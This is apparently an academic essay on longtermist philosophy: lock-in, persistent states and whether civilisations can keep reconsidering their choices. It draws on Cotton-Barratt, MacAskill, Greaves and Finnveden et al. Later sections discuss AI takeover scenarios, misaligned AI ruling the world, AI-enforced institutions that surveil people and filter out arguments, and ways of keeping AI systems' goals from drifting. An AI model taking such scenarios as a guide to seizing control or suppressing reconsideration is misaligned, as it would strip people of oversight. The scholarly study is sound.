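# Lock-in, later reflection, and whether to rule out particular risks for ever

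## The two claims and the picture of the future behind them

Some states of a civilisation are likely to last for a very long time once it enters them. Extinction is one, and a world government that no rival can overthrow might be another. Philosophers who work on the very long-term future are especially interested in such states because most of what people do today has no predictable effect ten thousand years ahead, but steering towards or away from a lasting state does. They disagree about which lasting states, if any, people should try to bring about now. One tempting, purely defensive candidate is a world arranged so that a particular danger, such as an engineered pandemic, can never happen.

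Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on existential risk, was sceptical of such projects near the end of his short essay *Beyond Maxipok* (2024). He made two claims. The first is that most stable states, apart from good reflective governance (roughly, a civilisation that decides well and keeps examining how it decides), may end up cutting humanity off from the ability to consider things properly later. The second is about locking in the avoidance of certain risks, so that it lasts more or less for ever. He allows that this might be possible without otherwise committing a civilisation to a direction, meaning its values, how it governs itself and how it uses its resources. But he guesses that it will typically not look better than simply working to reduce those risks robustly in the foreseeable future.

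Both claims are hedged. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and "may" means that the claim about reflection describes a danger of these states, not a certainty. In the claim about avoidance, "perhaps" puts in doubt whether any neutral arrangement exists, while "guess" and "typically" allow that one might sometimes be the better choice. So a single good example of permanent avoidance would not refute Cotton-Barratt, but a common class of such examples would. He gives very little argument for the claims, which take up three sentences, after one in which he calls himself fairly sceptical that other kinds of lasting intervention should be high priorities. Most of their support has to come from the picture of the future that he draws earlier in the essay.

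### Five kinds of future

*Beyond Maxipok* gives a rough chart, which Cotton-Barratt calls a cartoon, of how likely and how good different futures are. He ranks them by how good their outcomes are, using a broadly consequentialist standard of the sort he might come to accept on reflection. In this picture, non-futures, which early extinction would lead to, have close to zero total value. Hellish futures are very bad, but he gives them only a small probability. Bad futures and fine futures each have a reasonable probability, but the total harm or good in them is small compared with the extremes. Great futures also have a reasonable probability, and they are all about as good as one another and far better than almost anything else.

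An example with invented numbers shows why the extremes then dominate. Suppose a great future is worth 100, a fine one 1 and a non-future 0, and fine futures have a probability of 30 per cent. Doubling the value of every fine future would raise the overall expected value by 0.3, while moving one percentage point of probability from fine to great would raise it by 0.99. Likewise, a small chance of a hellish future can outweigh a large chance of a merely bad one.

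Cotton-Barratt explains the gap between fine and great futures by arguing that people have to get many decisions right to come anywhere near the best future open to them, and that they will almost never do so by luck. If there were twenty such decisions, each with an even chance of going right, all twenty would go right about once in a million tries. A process that got each one right 99 times in 100 would get all twenty right about 82 per cent of the time. So in nearly all great futures, some process should be making good decisions systematically. Such a process would probably get almost everything right, which is why the great futures cluster together. In a March 2025 note in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, he described the situation as "sort of a race" to have a good process steering before a bad one.

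This relies on the idea that good processes of reflection lead to similar results. Cotton-Barratt says he mostly accepts some version of that idea, but he also offers a weaker premise that would be enough, which is that people currently have no strong reason to prefer one adequate process to another.

Critics have also focused on this gap. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against a sharper thesis they call Dichotomy, which holds that the value of the future falls almost entirely into two clusters, one near zero and one very high, whatever anyone does. They warn against inferring which outcomes are likely from the range of possible ones. Almost no arrangements of matter are working cars, yet car makers reliably produce them. Future people will not choose at random either, and people who try to do good with partly mistaken views might bring about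 a future between fine and great. MacAskill and Assadi's other main objection is that different groups may divide up the resources of space. If some groups use their share superbly and others waste theirs, the total value could be anywhere between the two clusters.

Cotton-Barratt had noticed the divided worlds but set them aside because he thought trade between groups makes such outcomes less likely. Replying to the critics in a comment in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he proposed a looser version of Dichotomy, having found the sharp version relatively implausible to start with. On the looser version, most things that people could lock in with predictable long-term effects, and that lead away from the best outcomes, leave the world with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. He granted that an even split of the universe between a good civilisation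 and a useless one would be an exception. The looser version is enough to support claims that only say "most" and "typically". It is still an intuition, though, and the objection about likely outcomes also applies to it, since nobody has shown that a few mistakes would usually remove nine tenths of the possible value.

### Two horizons

Knowing that great futures matter most gives little guidance on what to do, because nobody can foresee how things will play out. *Beyond Maxipok* distinguishes two horizons. The Planning Horizon is about as far ahead as people can make sensible plans and prepare for specific events. It depends on the domain and on who is planning, but Cotton-Barratt thinks it is usually less than twenty years away. Beyond the Foresight Horizon, people usually cannot predict anything meaningful about the effects of their actions. He finds it hard to reason about anything more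 than a thousand years away, and thinks this horizon may be much closer than that. If technological change speeds up, both horizons move nearer in calendar time. Between the two, people cannot prepare for specific events, but they can still take broad measures, such as making a society more truthful or better at cooperating.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, call the underlying worry the washing-out hypothesis. It holds that the expected difference between one action and another shrinks with time, fast enough that near-term effects usually matter most. Actual differences can persist, since almost any act changes the far future, if only by changing who meets whom and therefore who is born. But nobody can tell beforehand whether those changes will be for better or worse, so they give no reason to act one way or the other.

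Greaves and MacAskill accept that washing out happens for some decisions, and then describe a situation in which it does not. A persistent state is a set of possible states of the world at a single moment such that a world that enters the set can be expected to stay in it for an extremely long time. Suppose there are at least two persistent states, one much better than the other, and the world is in neither but may soon settle into one. If people can do something now that changes the odds of which one it settles into, the effect of doing it lasts as long as the persistent states do.

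Some figures, again invented, show the difference. Suppose an action improves the world by one unit a year at first, and the expected improvement halves every century. The total is about 144 units, however long the future is. Suppose another action shifts one chance in a thousand from a worse persistent state to a better one. If the better state is worth one unit a year more and each would last a million years, the expected gain is 1,000 units, and it grows the longer the states last. This is why people who want to affect the world beyond the Foresight Horizon keep returning to persistent states.

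### Attractors, basins and extinction

Beisner et al. (2003) describe how ecologists picture lasting states in lakes, fisheries and other living communities, using a ball on a hilly surface. Each point on the surface stands for a state the system could be in, and the ball marks its current state. Left alone, the ball rolls downhill and settles at the bottom of a valley. That resting place is an attractor, a state or repeating pattern of states that the system tends to stay in once it is there. The slopes leading down to it form its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the ball ends up there.

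The ball can leave the basin if something pushes it over the ridge or if the landscape changes underneath it. The width of the basin determines how big a push it takes. The steepness of the sides determines how quickly the ball rolls back, which matters when pushes come one after another. On a gentle slope, the ball may still be partway up when the next push comes, and a smaller push can then send it over. The landscape changes in shallow lakes, for example, when nutrients slowly build up in clear water. The basin that represents the clear state gets shallower, until a slight difference in spring conditions is enough to tip the lake into a murky state full of algae.

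A civilisation could enter an attractor's basin and start moving towards the attractor long before it arrives, while daily life still looks normal. An order that can survive any revolt might still fall to a slow change in technology or climate, so calling it stable for the very long run means claiming that it can survive changes in the underlying conditions as well as shocks.

Extinction is the plainest case of such a state, because nobody is left to push the ball back out of the basin. Greaves and MacAskill think the chance that humans would evolve a second time is minuscule. *Beyond Maxipok* concedes in a footnote that some other intelligent life might arise, which a full analysis would have to count. The basin also includes some states short of extinction, such as one with a few scattered survivors, too few to keep their numbers up.

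Greaves and MacAskill treat humanity's continued existence as persistent too, since its expected duration is vast even though it could end early. Ordinary safety work can therefore have lasting effects. NASA, for example, began a survey of near-Earth asteroids in 1996, and by 2012 it had tracked more than 90 per cent of those at least a kilometre across, for about $71 million. If that work ever helps to prevent human extinction, the benefit will last as long as humanity does, even though the survey did not bind later generations. The fact that temporary measures can have permanent effects is a large part of what makes the claim about avoidance plausible.

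### Maxipok and the second target

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives two examples of the second kind: a totalitarian world regime that nobody ever escapes, and a future in which a powerful AI takes control and leads civilisation somewhere nearly worthless, even if it keeps some humans alive, much as people now conserve giant pandas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a principle he called Maxipok, which says that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He said it was "at best" a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion. Cotton-Barratt thinks Maxipok rests on the argument about horizons. If nothing else they do makes a lasting difference, people can at least try to make sure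 that the world is not in the basin of existential catastrophe when it reaches the Foresight Horizon.

MacAskill and Assadi show what the rule leaves out with a little algebra. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if people do avoid it, counting catastrophe itself as zero. Write $b$ for a baseline in which someone simply wastes the resources at hand, and $x$ for the action under consideration. The gain from $x$ is then

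$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

The left-hand term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The right-hand term is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe comes, and anyone who follows Maxipok to the letter ignores it. In their example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government. Such a government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, lowering the value of civilisation at all later times by 5 per cent. The left-hand term is plus 1 per cent of $K_b$ and the right-hand term is minus 5 per cent, so Maxipok favours the world government even though it would do more harm than good.

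The numbers are stipulated, so they show only that the rule can fail. Cotton-Barratt objected that a heuristic cannot be true or false, and that what matters is how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might adopt. That objection is fair given Bostrom's own wording, but it does not help anyone who treats Maxipok as the only consideration, which Cotton-Barratt himself does not do.

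He adds a second target, good reflective governance, meaning a region of possible worlds whose starting point and processes of reflection are good enough to lead eventually to something great. He wants to make the world more likely to enter this region before the Foresight Horizon, but thinks it premature to rush there within the Planning Horizon, because nobody yet knows what good reflective governance requires.

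### What the claims leave to settle

To test the claim about reflection, we need to know what in a stable state stops later people from thinking again, or from acting on what they conclude. In *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt imagines the world in the hands of a thoughtful "paperclipper" (an agent that cares only about making paperclips), or of a reflective dictatorship that ends up missing what is valuable. Plenty of thinking goes on in both, so whether they have lost the ability to consider things properly depends on what "properly" requires. The claim is also unclear about how common such closure is. "Most" could mean most of the stable states anyone can describe, or most of those that people are at all likely to end up in, and the example of the car shows how much the two can differ.

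The claim about avoidance depends on whether anyone can rule out one danger for ever and still leave the future's direction open. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter forum version of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, suggested that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on locking in particular values, or even a procedure for making decisions. Each side's interest in keeping an agreement can sustain it for now, but a permanent agreement probably needs an enforcer that nobody can remove, and somebody has to decide who controls it. Even if a neutral arrangement is possible, it has to do better than putting the same effort into lowering the risk over the next few centuries and leaving later generations free to change course.

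## What lock-in is, and what being able to reconsider requires

Cotton-Barratt's claim about reflection depends on when a state counts as stable and on what people would need to be able to reconsider. Writers on the very long term usually call this kind of stability lock-in, but they define it in at least three ways. All three definitions cover extinction, though they differ on cases such as a ruler who could step down at any time and never will.

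### States that nobody can leave

In everyday use, being locked in means having no way out. Ord (2020) uses the term in roughly that sense in *The precipice*, a book about existential risk. For him, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". He sorts existential catastrophes by which aspects get locked in, so the result may be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

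Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, reject this definition because it depends on who is able to make the change. They ask whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make extremely stable institutions feasible, so they have to consider officials built to dislike certain changes. Such officials might have every means of amending a constitution but never want to, which makes it hard to say whether the constitution is impossible to change.

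Very little ever becomes strictly impossible, also. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could reassemble humanity atom by atom. Counting only realistic possibilities would bring in probability, because how realistic a possibility is depends on how probable it is. In her less fanciful example, a global dictatorship is almost sure to last until humanity dies out but has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, but the takeover still seems like an existential catastrophe. Ord's "almost" allows for such cases, but it makes his definition one about probability.

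MacAskill also objects, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that defining lock-in as being unable to leave misses some of the central scenarios the idea should cover. The essay was written for Forethought, which researches how to prepare for advanced AI. In these scenarios, powerful people might shape society in a certain way and keep shaping it that way indefinitely. They could change their views and then change the society, but they won't. The objection seems right, because a ruler's ability to give up power would not help people living under him ten thousand years from now if he never used it.

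### States that will probably last

Lock-in is better defined by how likely a state is to continue. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi use the term for a civilisation's entry into a state, or its basin of attraction, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. This definition covers both a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of ending and a ruler who refuses to change course.

*What is Lock-In?*, a survey of definitions published by the group Formation Research, offers one that people could measure. A feature of the world is locked in if it stays constant, within reasonable error bounds, from one time until a much later time. The Great Wall of China and the pyramids of Giza both qualify, even though some of their bricks and stones have moved. But this definition covers anything that has lasted, including things that were unlikely to last. A regime with an even chance of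 falling in any decade has about one chance in a thousand of surviving a century, and if it did survive, the reason would be luck rather than stability.

If the definition depends on likelihood, we have to decide whose probabilities to use. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather and the DNA of people not yet born as random. An institution is very stable if this observer would give it a very high chance of lasting a very long time. We can be unsure what probability the observer would give, so it can make sense to think that an institution is 50 per cent likely to be very stable.

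An example from Greaves shows why lock-in shouldn't be defined by ordinary people's beliefs. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still reasonably hopes, given their evidence, for a successful revolt. If lock-in depended on what most people had reason to believe, it would happen on the day they found out. For the well-informed observer it happens at the takeover, which is surely the better date. Greaves is asking when the existential catastrophe happens, and she prefers another way to reach the same answer. She still uses the evidence of whoever is judging, but considers only what an event would cause and ignores what it would reveal.

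The other difficulty is deciding what counts as the same state. MacAskill notes in the Forethought essay that a loose standard includes things nobody would call lock-in. For example, the world will very probably have some government for as long as it has people, but that determines almost nothing about the future. A strict standard leaves out societies that keep changing but only within a narrow range of paths, such as an endless run of booms and busts. It also leaves out turning points. If either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrives, the winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still affect how good the future is in the very long run.

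### Events that narrow the future

Finnveden and colleagues therefore say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance afterwards. Suppose the well-informed observer gives each of ten systems of world government a 10 per cent chance of prevailing in the end. After some event, the observer gives two of them 49 per cent each and the other eight a combined 2 per cent. The form of government is now locked in to one of two, although nobody can tell which, and neither has to exist yet.

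The definition also covers events that do not put anyone in charge. One of their examples is a wave of space settlement in which many independent groups set off in different directions, after which no authority can ever coordinate them all. The definition excludes any feature that was never in doubt, because no event can have locked it in. *What is Lock-In?* treats the Earth's fairly steady temperature as a neutral sort of lock-in, but this definition would not count it if nobody was ever uncertain about it.

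Finnveden and colleagues worry most about global value lock-in. Powerful actors in a civilisation might at first end up adopting any of many different values. Once lock-in happens, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor there will ever adopt values from outside it. Several rival powers that will never change their minds would be enough, even without a single ruler. Finnveden and colleagues count it as lock-in if it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the long-run future is, even if, say, contact with aliens ends it after a billion years. It may also have no clear starting date, since a group that reflects for centuries and grows steadily more confident in its values might end up with very stable ones without ever deciding to fix them.

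MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he thinks it shows why the word is awkward. Nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how big a reduction is "significant", so there is no clear line between lock-in and weaker kinds of influence. He prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily not have happened, if it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if knowing about it should change how good we expect the far future to be. On this view, a global dictatorship matters even if the dictator might one day hand over power. It makes bad futures more likely, though the range of possible futures may stay wide.

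That concept is good for choosing priorities, because a reform that raised the chance of democratic values prevailing for ever from 50 to 55 per cent could be enormously valuable without ruling out any outcome. But Cotton-Barratt's claims are about states that a civilisation enters and then stays in, so they require the narrower concept. From here on, lock-in means an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely for some feature of the world than before.

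Finnveden and colleagues admit that this definition has a drawback. It does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess about how society should be from a thoughtful society that has already reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind, but remains open to doing so. The observer would be equally confident about both, though the difference between them is central for Cotton-Barratt.

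### What thinking again takes

To tell them apart, we need an account of later reflection, which is the ability of future decision-makers to consider options properly and act on their conclusions. None of these authors spells out what that ability requires, so the four requirements below are an original proposal.

- Option: the alternative still exists.
- Examination: someone is free to examine it and capable of doing so.
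- Influence: what they conclude can change what the decision-makers want.
- Power: the decision-makers can act on what they now want.

Suppose a country is wondering whether its plan to clear an ancient forest was a mistake. If loggers have already felled the forest, the country no longer has the option of keeping it. If the government jails ecologists, nobody can examine the question. If the ecologists are free and the ministers believe their report but care only about timber revenue, the report has no influence on what the ministers decide. If the report does persuade the ministers, but a foreign army controls the forest and goes on cutting, they lack the power to stop it.

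The requirements have to connect, so that the conclusions of people who think freely can reach and move the people who have power. *What is Lock-In?* sets out Ord's three kinds of dystopia, which break this connection at different places. In an undesired dystopia, people don't want the world they have but can hardly ever coordinate to change it, so they lack power. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants that world and imposes it on the rest, who have neither the power to change it nor any influence on those who do. In a desired dystopia, people want their world because they are misguided. They may have all the power they need, but they lack examination, influence, or both.

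A civilisation loses later reflection only when it is very likely to go on missing at least one of the four requirements for an extremely long time. Wartime censorship that is lifted after five years interrupts later reflection without ending it. The loss of later reflection is therefore itself a lock-in, one that locks in people's inability to reconsider.

Influence separates the rash decision from the thoughtful society, and we can test for it by asking what would happen if a good objection came up. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who uses some future technology to edit his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith. No objection, however good, would change his mind. Suppose instead that a society has argued for a thousand years about how to share its resources and has settled on an answer. It would reopen the matter if someone found a mistake, but after so much argument nobody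 is likely to find one. We could predict with equal confidence that the zealot and the society will each hold their current views in another thousand years, but only the society's views could still change through later reflection. Good reflective governance can therefore be both a stable state and an exception to Cotton-Barratt's claim.

### Open on some questions and closed on others

Both lock-in and later reflection apply to one question at a time. A constitution might fix for ever that adults can vote while leaving voters free to decide everything else. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that only certain people's decisions can change. They think it could plausibly be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. *What is Lock-In?* suggests locking in a rule against ever banning criticism,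 which would close one question to protect examination of all the others. The same survey cautions against going much further, because a society that keeps improving may never reach a point where it can be comfortable locking anything in.

Keeping options open is different from protecting later reflection. The researcher Daniel Dewey once suggested defining existential risk as a reduction in the number of options available. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a 2015 paper by Cotton-Barratt and Ord, thought this approach would probably fail, because any objective count of options seemed likely to become a count of how many particles people have and how many ways they could arrange them.

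Even a perfect count of the remaining options would leave out what matters here, which is people's ability to judge them. A regime could leave every star untouched, with all its possible uses intact, and still forbid anyone to discuss what to do with them. Miners who exhaust a coal seam remove an option permanently but don't affect anyone's ability to judge the rest. Keeping options open can even conflict with protecting that ability. Letting anyone build a doomsday weapon keeps an option open, but the weapon might kill everyone who could have judged whether the option was worth having. If great futures depend on getting many decisions right, as Cotton-Barratt thinks, then people should usually be willing to give up a few options to protect their ability to judge the others.

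### Five hard cases

Extinction is a lock-in on all three definitions, if we ignore quantum fluctuations. It locks in the absence of humans very firmly, but the absence of civilisation much less so. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens eventually settle our part of space at around 50 per cent. These guesses imply at most about a one in four chance that the region stays empty. Of the requirements for reconsidering, extinction removes examination, because nobody is left to think, as well as influence and power. The physical options mostly survive.

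An immortal dictator who might change his mind is harder to classify. He can leave his current policy whenever he likes, so on the "cannot leave" definition nothing is locked in. On the other two definitions, the answer depends on how likely he is to change course, and small chances add up over such long periods. If he has a 1 per cent chance each century of changing course for good, there is about a 63 per cent chance that he will have done so within ten thousand years. After a hundred thousand years, the original policy has about one chance in 23,000 of still being in force. In the dictatorship Greaves describes, by contrast, 1 per cent is the chance of escape over the whole future. For the immortal dictator's policy to be locked in on either of these definitions, the chance that he changes his mind each century has to keep falling fast enough that the total stays small.

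A dictator's subjects lack power, whatever they think. The dictator has the options and the power, so whether later reflection can change the outcome depends on examination and influence. MacAskill expects dictators to reflect less than other people, because they face no pressure to justify their views and never have to hear opposing ones. MacAskill and Assadi add that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, which would be a failure of influence. Or he might choose never to learn it, in case it changed what he wanted, which would be a failure of examination. If he does listen, and what he hears can move him, later reflection is still possible, but it depends entirely on him.

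The thoughtful paperclipper from *Beyond Maxipok* can reflect for ever. It too has the means to change course, so it isn't locked in under the "cannot leave" definition, but it is under the other two. If it holds all the power, this is global value lock-in. The requirement of influence fails only on the question that matters, because good arguments will change how it makes paperclips but no argument will change its wish to make them. Any surviving humans also lack power, which matters because Cotton-Barratt worried about states that cut "us" off.

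An agent might instead be willing to revise its deepest values but start so far from anything worthwhile that no amount of revision gets it there. Cotton-Barratt's reflective dictatorship that ultimately misses what is valuable might be like this. Such an agent meets all four requirements. It has later reflection but lacks the good starting point that good reflective governance also needs. Treating it as a real exception to the claim about reflection is more informative than saying it doesn't consider things "properly" because it began in the wrong place. If we said that, only states heading somewhere good would allow proper consideration, and the claim would be true almost by definition.

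In a permanent cycle of boom and collapse, population, technology and government never stay the same for long. A definition that requires a constant state excludes this case unless the cycle itself counts as the state, as it does when ecologists treat a repeating pattern as an attractor. The definition based on uncertainty avoids this problem, because an observer can be almost sure that the cycle will continue without knowing whether the year 50,000 will be a good one. During the booms, people may have plenty of options, free universities and leaders who listen to them, but they cannot make any decision outlast the next collapse. If they ever escaped the cycle, it would not have been permanent. During the collapses, examination also fails if the survivors lose their records and spend their days looking for food.

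An enforced ban on a single weapon is the narrowest of these cases. Finnveden and colleagues include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction among the goals that an AI-run institution could preserve, and they expect many groups to agree that some catastrophes must not happen even once. If nobody can remove the enforcer, all three definitions count the absence of the weapon as locked in, though they leave open whether anything else is. The option still exists physically, since the laws of nature allow the weapon. But even if people study the ban, conclude that it was a mistake and persuade every government on Earth, it will stay in force, so they have lost the power to change course on this one question. The loss spreads further if the enforcer can prevent the weapon only by stopping people from learning the science behind it. People then also lose the ability to examine the ban and every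 other question that the science could have helped to answer.

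## How a stable order shuts out later reflection

Every government so far has fallen or changed a great deal, so anyone who thinks a future one could stay the same for millions of years has to say what would be different. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people store a detailed account of almost any goal without losing any of it, and build institutions that pursue that goal faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years. They claim that this is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to do it. Their argument matters for Cotton-Barratt's claim about reflection because only some of the steps that keep an institution the same also stop people from reconsidering it.

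### What used to end regimes

Foreign powers ended many past regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years when it lost a world war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a state by doing better. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders. None has existed, but the technology to run one is recent, so we can infer little about the future from that.

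Rulers also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Whatever its size, the effect could disappear, because medicine might one day stop people ageing and AI systems don't age.

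New technology has changed values too. Farming brought large groups together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such upheavals would stop once a civilisation had invented every major technology. They might stop mattering sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could let a rival overtake it.

Lastly, a revolt can overthrow a regime, either because soldiers and police join in or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to beat them. If loyal machines replaced soldiers and police, the regime would not have to worry about defections, and with enough machines it could defeat any rebels.

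Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that this list is complete. They use it to show, correctly, that past instability is weak evidence against future stability. But the same events also gave people chances to reconsider. A new leader can drop a predecessor's policy, and a prosperous neighbour can show that another way of living works. A world without such events would need something else to prompt people to rethink their choices.

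### Storing a goal without loss

Writing preserves much less than storing a whole mind would. The people who wrote the Bible didn't record enough of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. Finnveden and colleagues expect that future people could store entire minds. These might be detailed computer copies of human brains, or AI systems that had spent a long time asking an institution's founders how to handle awkward cases. Later officials could then ask the stored mind about situations that nobody foresaw.

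Digital copying would protect such a mind from decay. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each digit and use the majority value. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. The risk falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, and more efficient codes give the same protection with less storage.

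These calculations assume that errors are independent, which fails if a meteor hits the building and destroys every copy inside. The institution would therefore keep copies all over the Earth and eventually on other planets. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humans mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for years and kills plants, which would barely affect machines that ran on nuclear power.

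Storing the founders' wishes, even perfectly, removes none of the four requirements for later reflection (option, examination, influence and power), because a record doesn't make anyone obey it. If anything, a record helps later reflection, since people can't properly re-examine a decision when they have lost the reasons for it. Storage threatens later reflection when the stored mind has authority over living people.

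### Keeping the interpreters loyal

Error correction prevents accidental damage, but it doesn't stop AI systems from changing their minds when they process new information correctly. Systems that run an institution have to keep learning, and learning might shift their goals if those goals are mixed up with the rest of their thinking, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues can't rule this out, so they ask how an institution could stay the same even if the goals of individual systems drifted.

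One answer is to consult a copy of the original mind that has learned nothing since the founding. Whenever a decision is important or unclear, officials start up such a copy, brief it and ask for a ruling. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Since the briefing could affect the ruling, officials might brief several copies in different ways and have them debate the question. They could also reset the AI systems that do everyday work, and have less experienced copies supervise the ones that need long experience.

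A majority vote is enough to correct random drift. Many systems with slightly different backgrounds each judge the question, and the few that have drifted are outvoted. But a vote can't correct a change that affects all the voters for the same reason, and a good argument may cause such a change. If every fresh copy finds the argument convincing, the ruling changes. So resets and votes leave some room for later reflection, if someone presents the argument to the copies. But they also weaken examination, because a judge who starts from scratch every time can't build on centuries of thought.

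The institution also needs a way to distinguish drift from a sensible response to new facts. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs of drift:

- The better-informed system plainly contradicts values that the original stated clearly.
- A less-informed copy, on hearing a fair summary of the better-informed system's thinking, is confident that it has broken a rule the original never wanted broken.
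- The verdict depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which the system heard the arguments.

Checking for the second sign gives the more ignorant mind a veto over the wiser one. A devout mind stored in 1600, on hearing that its better-informed copy now wants to let heretics preach, might be quite sure that the copy had gone wrong. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that good decisions can easily sound terrible in summary, so the less-informed copy would need to set a very high bar for concluding that the other is mistaken. If the bar is too low, the requirement of influence fails, because people can discover that the founders were wrong but their discovery will count as a malfunction.

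### Blocking the thoughts that cause drift

Some arguments might keep setting off these alarms, or keep producing disagreements among the copies that no discussion can settle. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a cautious enough institution could stop its systems from engaging with such arguments. If it had to make a decision that depended on one, it could choose a safe but less than ideal option. It could also build weak AI systems that recognise the argument and keep it away from all its other systems.

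The institution might go further and refuse to investigate philosophical ideas it doesn't need. If it had enough power over the rest of the world, it could stop everyone else from investigating them too. It might then preserve a set of values that wouldn't withstand scrutiny "simply by preventing philosophical progress".

With only the internal filter, philosophers outside can still find the flaw in the official values, publish it and convince all their neighbours, but their conclusion has no influence because it never reaches the systems that make decisions. The worldwide ban also prevents the examination itself, because nobody may look for the flaw. The filter is more thorough than most human censorship. A human censor usually has to read the banned book and might come to agree with it, whereas a weak AI system might recognise an argument without being able to follow it, so nobody in power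 would ever have to understand the argument.

Neither measure distinguishes manipulative arguments from sound ones, because both pick out arguments by their effect on the listener. Finnveden and colleagues say in a disclaimer that their methods could reduce all kinds of change in values, including changes from reflection that they hope many actors would want. This is the strongest support their argument gives to Cotton-Barratt. If the people in charge want above all to keep their values the same, a good objection is as dangerous to them as a computer virus, so they have a reason to treat it the same way.

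How much an institution would need such measures depends partly on whether careful reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions. If it does, institutions that kept reflecting could not keep values very different from each other's, and only those that refused to reflect would stay as they were. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few would refuse.

The most extreme option is to halt technological progress as well, so that no dilemma arises that the founders hadn't already considered. An institution that did this too early might never leave the Earth, where complex life probably has only one or two billion years left. Still, Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that people could build an order that lasted millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing completely. Such an order would also leave the least room for later reflection.

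This argument shows that a frightened institution could end reflection to protect itself, but not that institutions in most stable orders would be frightened enough to do so. Finnveden and colleagues present the blocking of arguments as a fallback for when nothing else works. They expect that officials could usually find out why two systems disagreed and adjust the design, and they think stability could plausibly take much less effort than their scheme.

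### Keeping rivals out

An institution also has to survive people who oppose it. Finnveden and colleagues consider one that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it likes. Those systems do all the essential work, so a strike would achieve nothing. The institution could also assign each person an AI system to watch them. In 2022, chips that probably did at least as much processing as a human brain could be rented for about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to fall.

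The institution might manage with much less control. It would have to prevent others from acquiring weapons powerful enough to threaten it, and from leaving for parts of space it doesn't govern. It might also need to stop some ideas from spreading, although Finnveden and colleagues think this is unlikely. Human dictators fear ideas because they depend on human supporters, whereas loyal machines would keep guarding the institution whatever the population believed. Finnveden and colleagues make exceptions for ideas that could destabilise the machines themselves and for technologies, such as better AI, that could threaten the institution's control.

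An all-powerful regime could therefore allow free universities, and its subjects could think as well as anyone ever has. But they would lack the power to act on their conclusions, and the regime would have no need to listen. Even so, subjects need not be powerless, because the same machines could prevent armed revolts and also enforce election results.

Finnveden and colleagues call the arguments about storage and about rivals solid, but they are less sure about loyalty. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't show that they have thought of every source of drift. The scheme also requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. They think a dominant institution would face an easier version of it, since it could use slow and wasteful methods without fear of competitors. If nobody solves the problem,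 they expect that misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world, so failure would probably not restore ordinary politics. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20 per cent fairly robust.

### Closing minds without a censor

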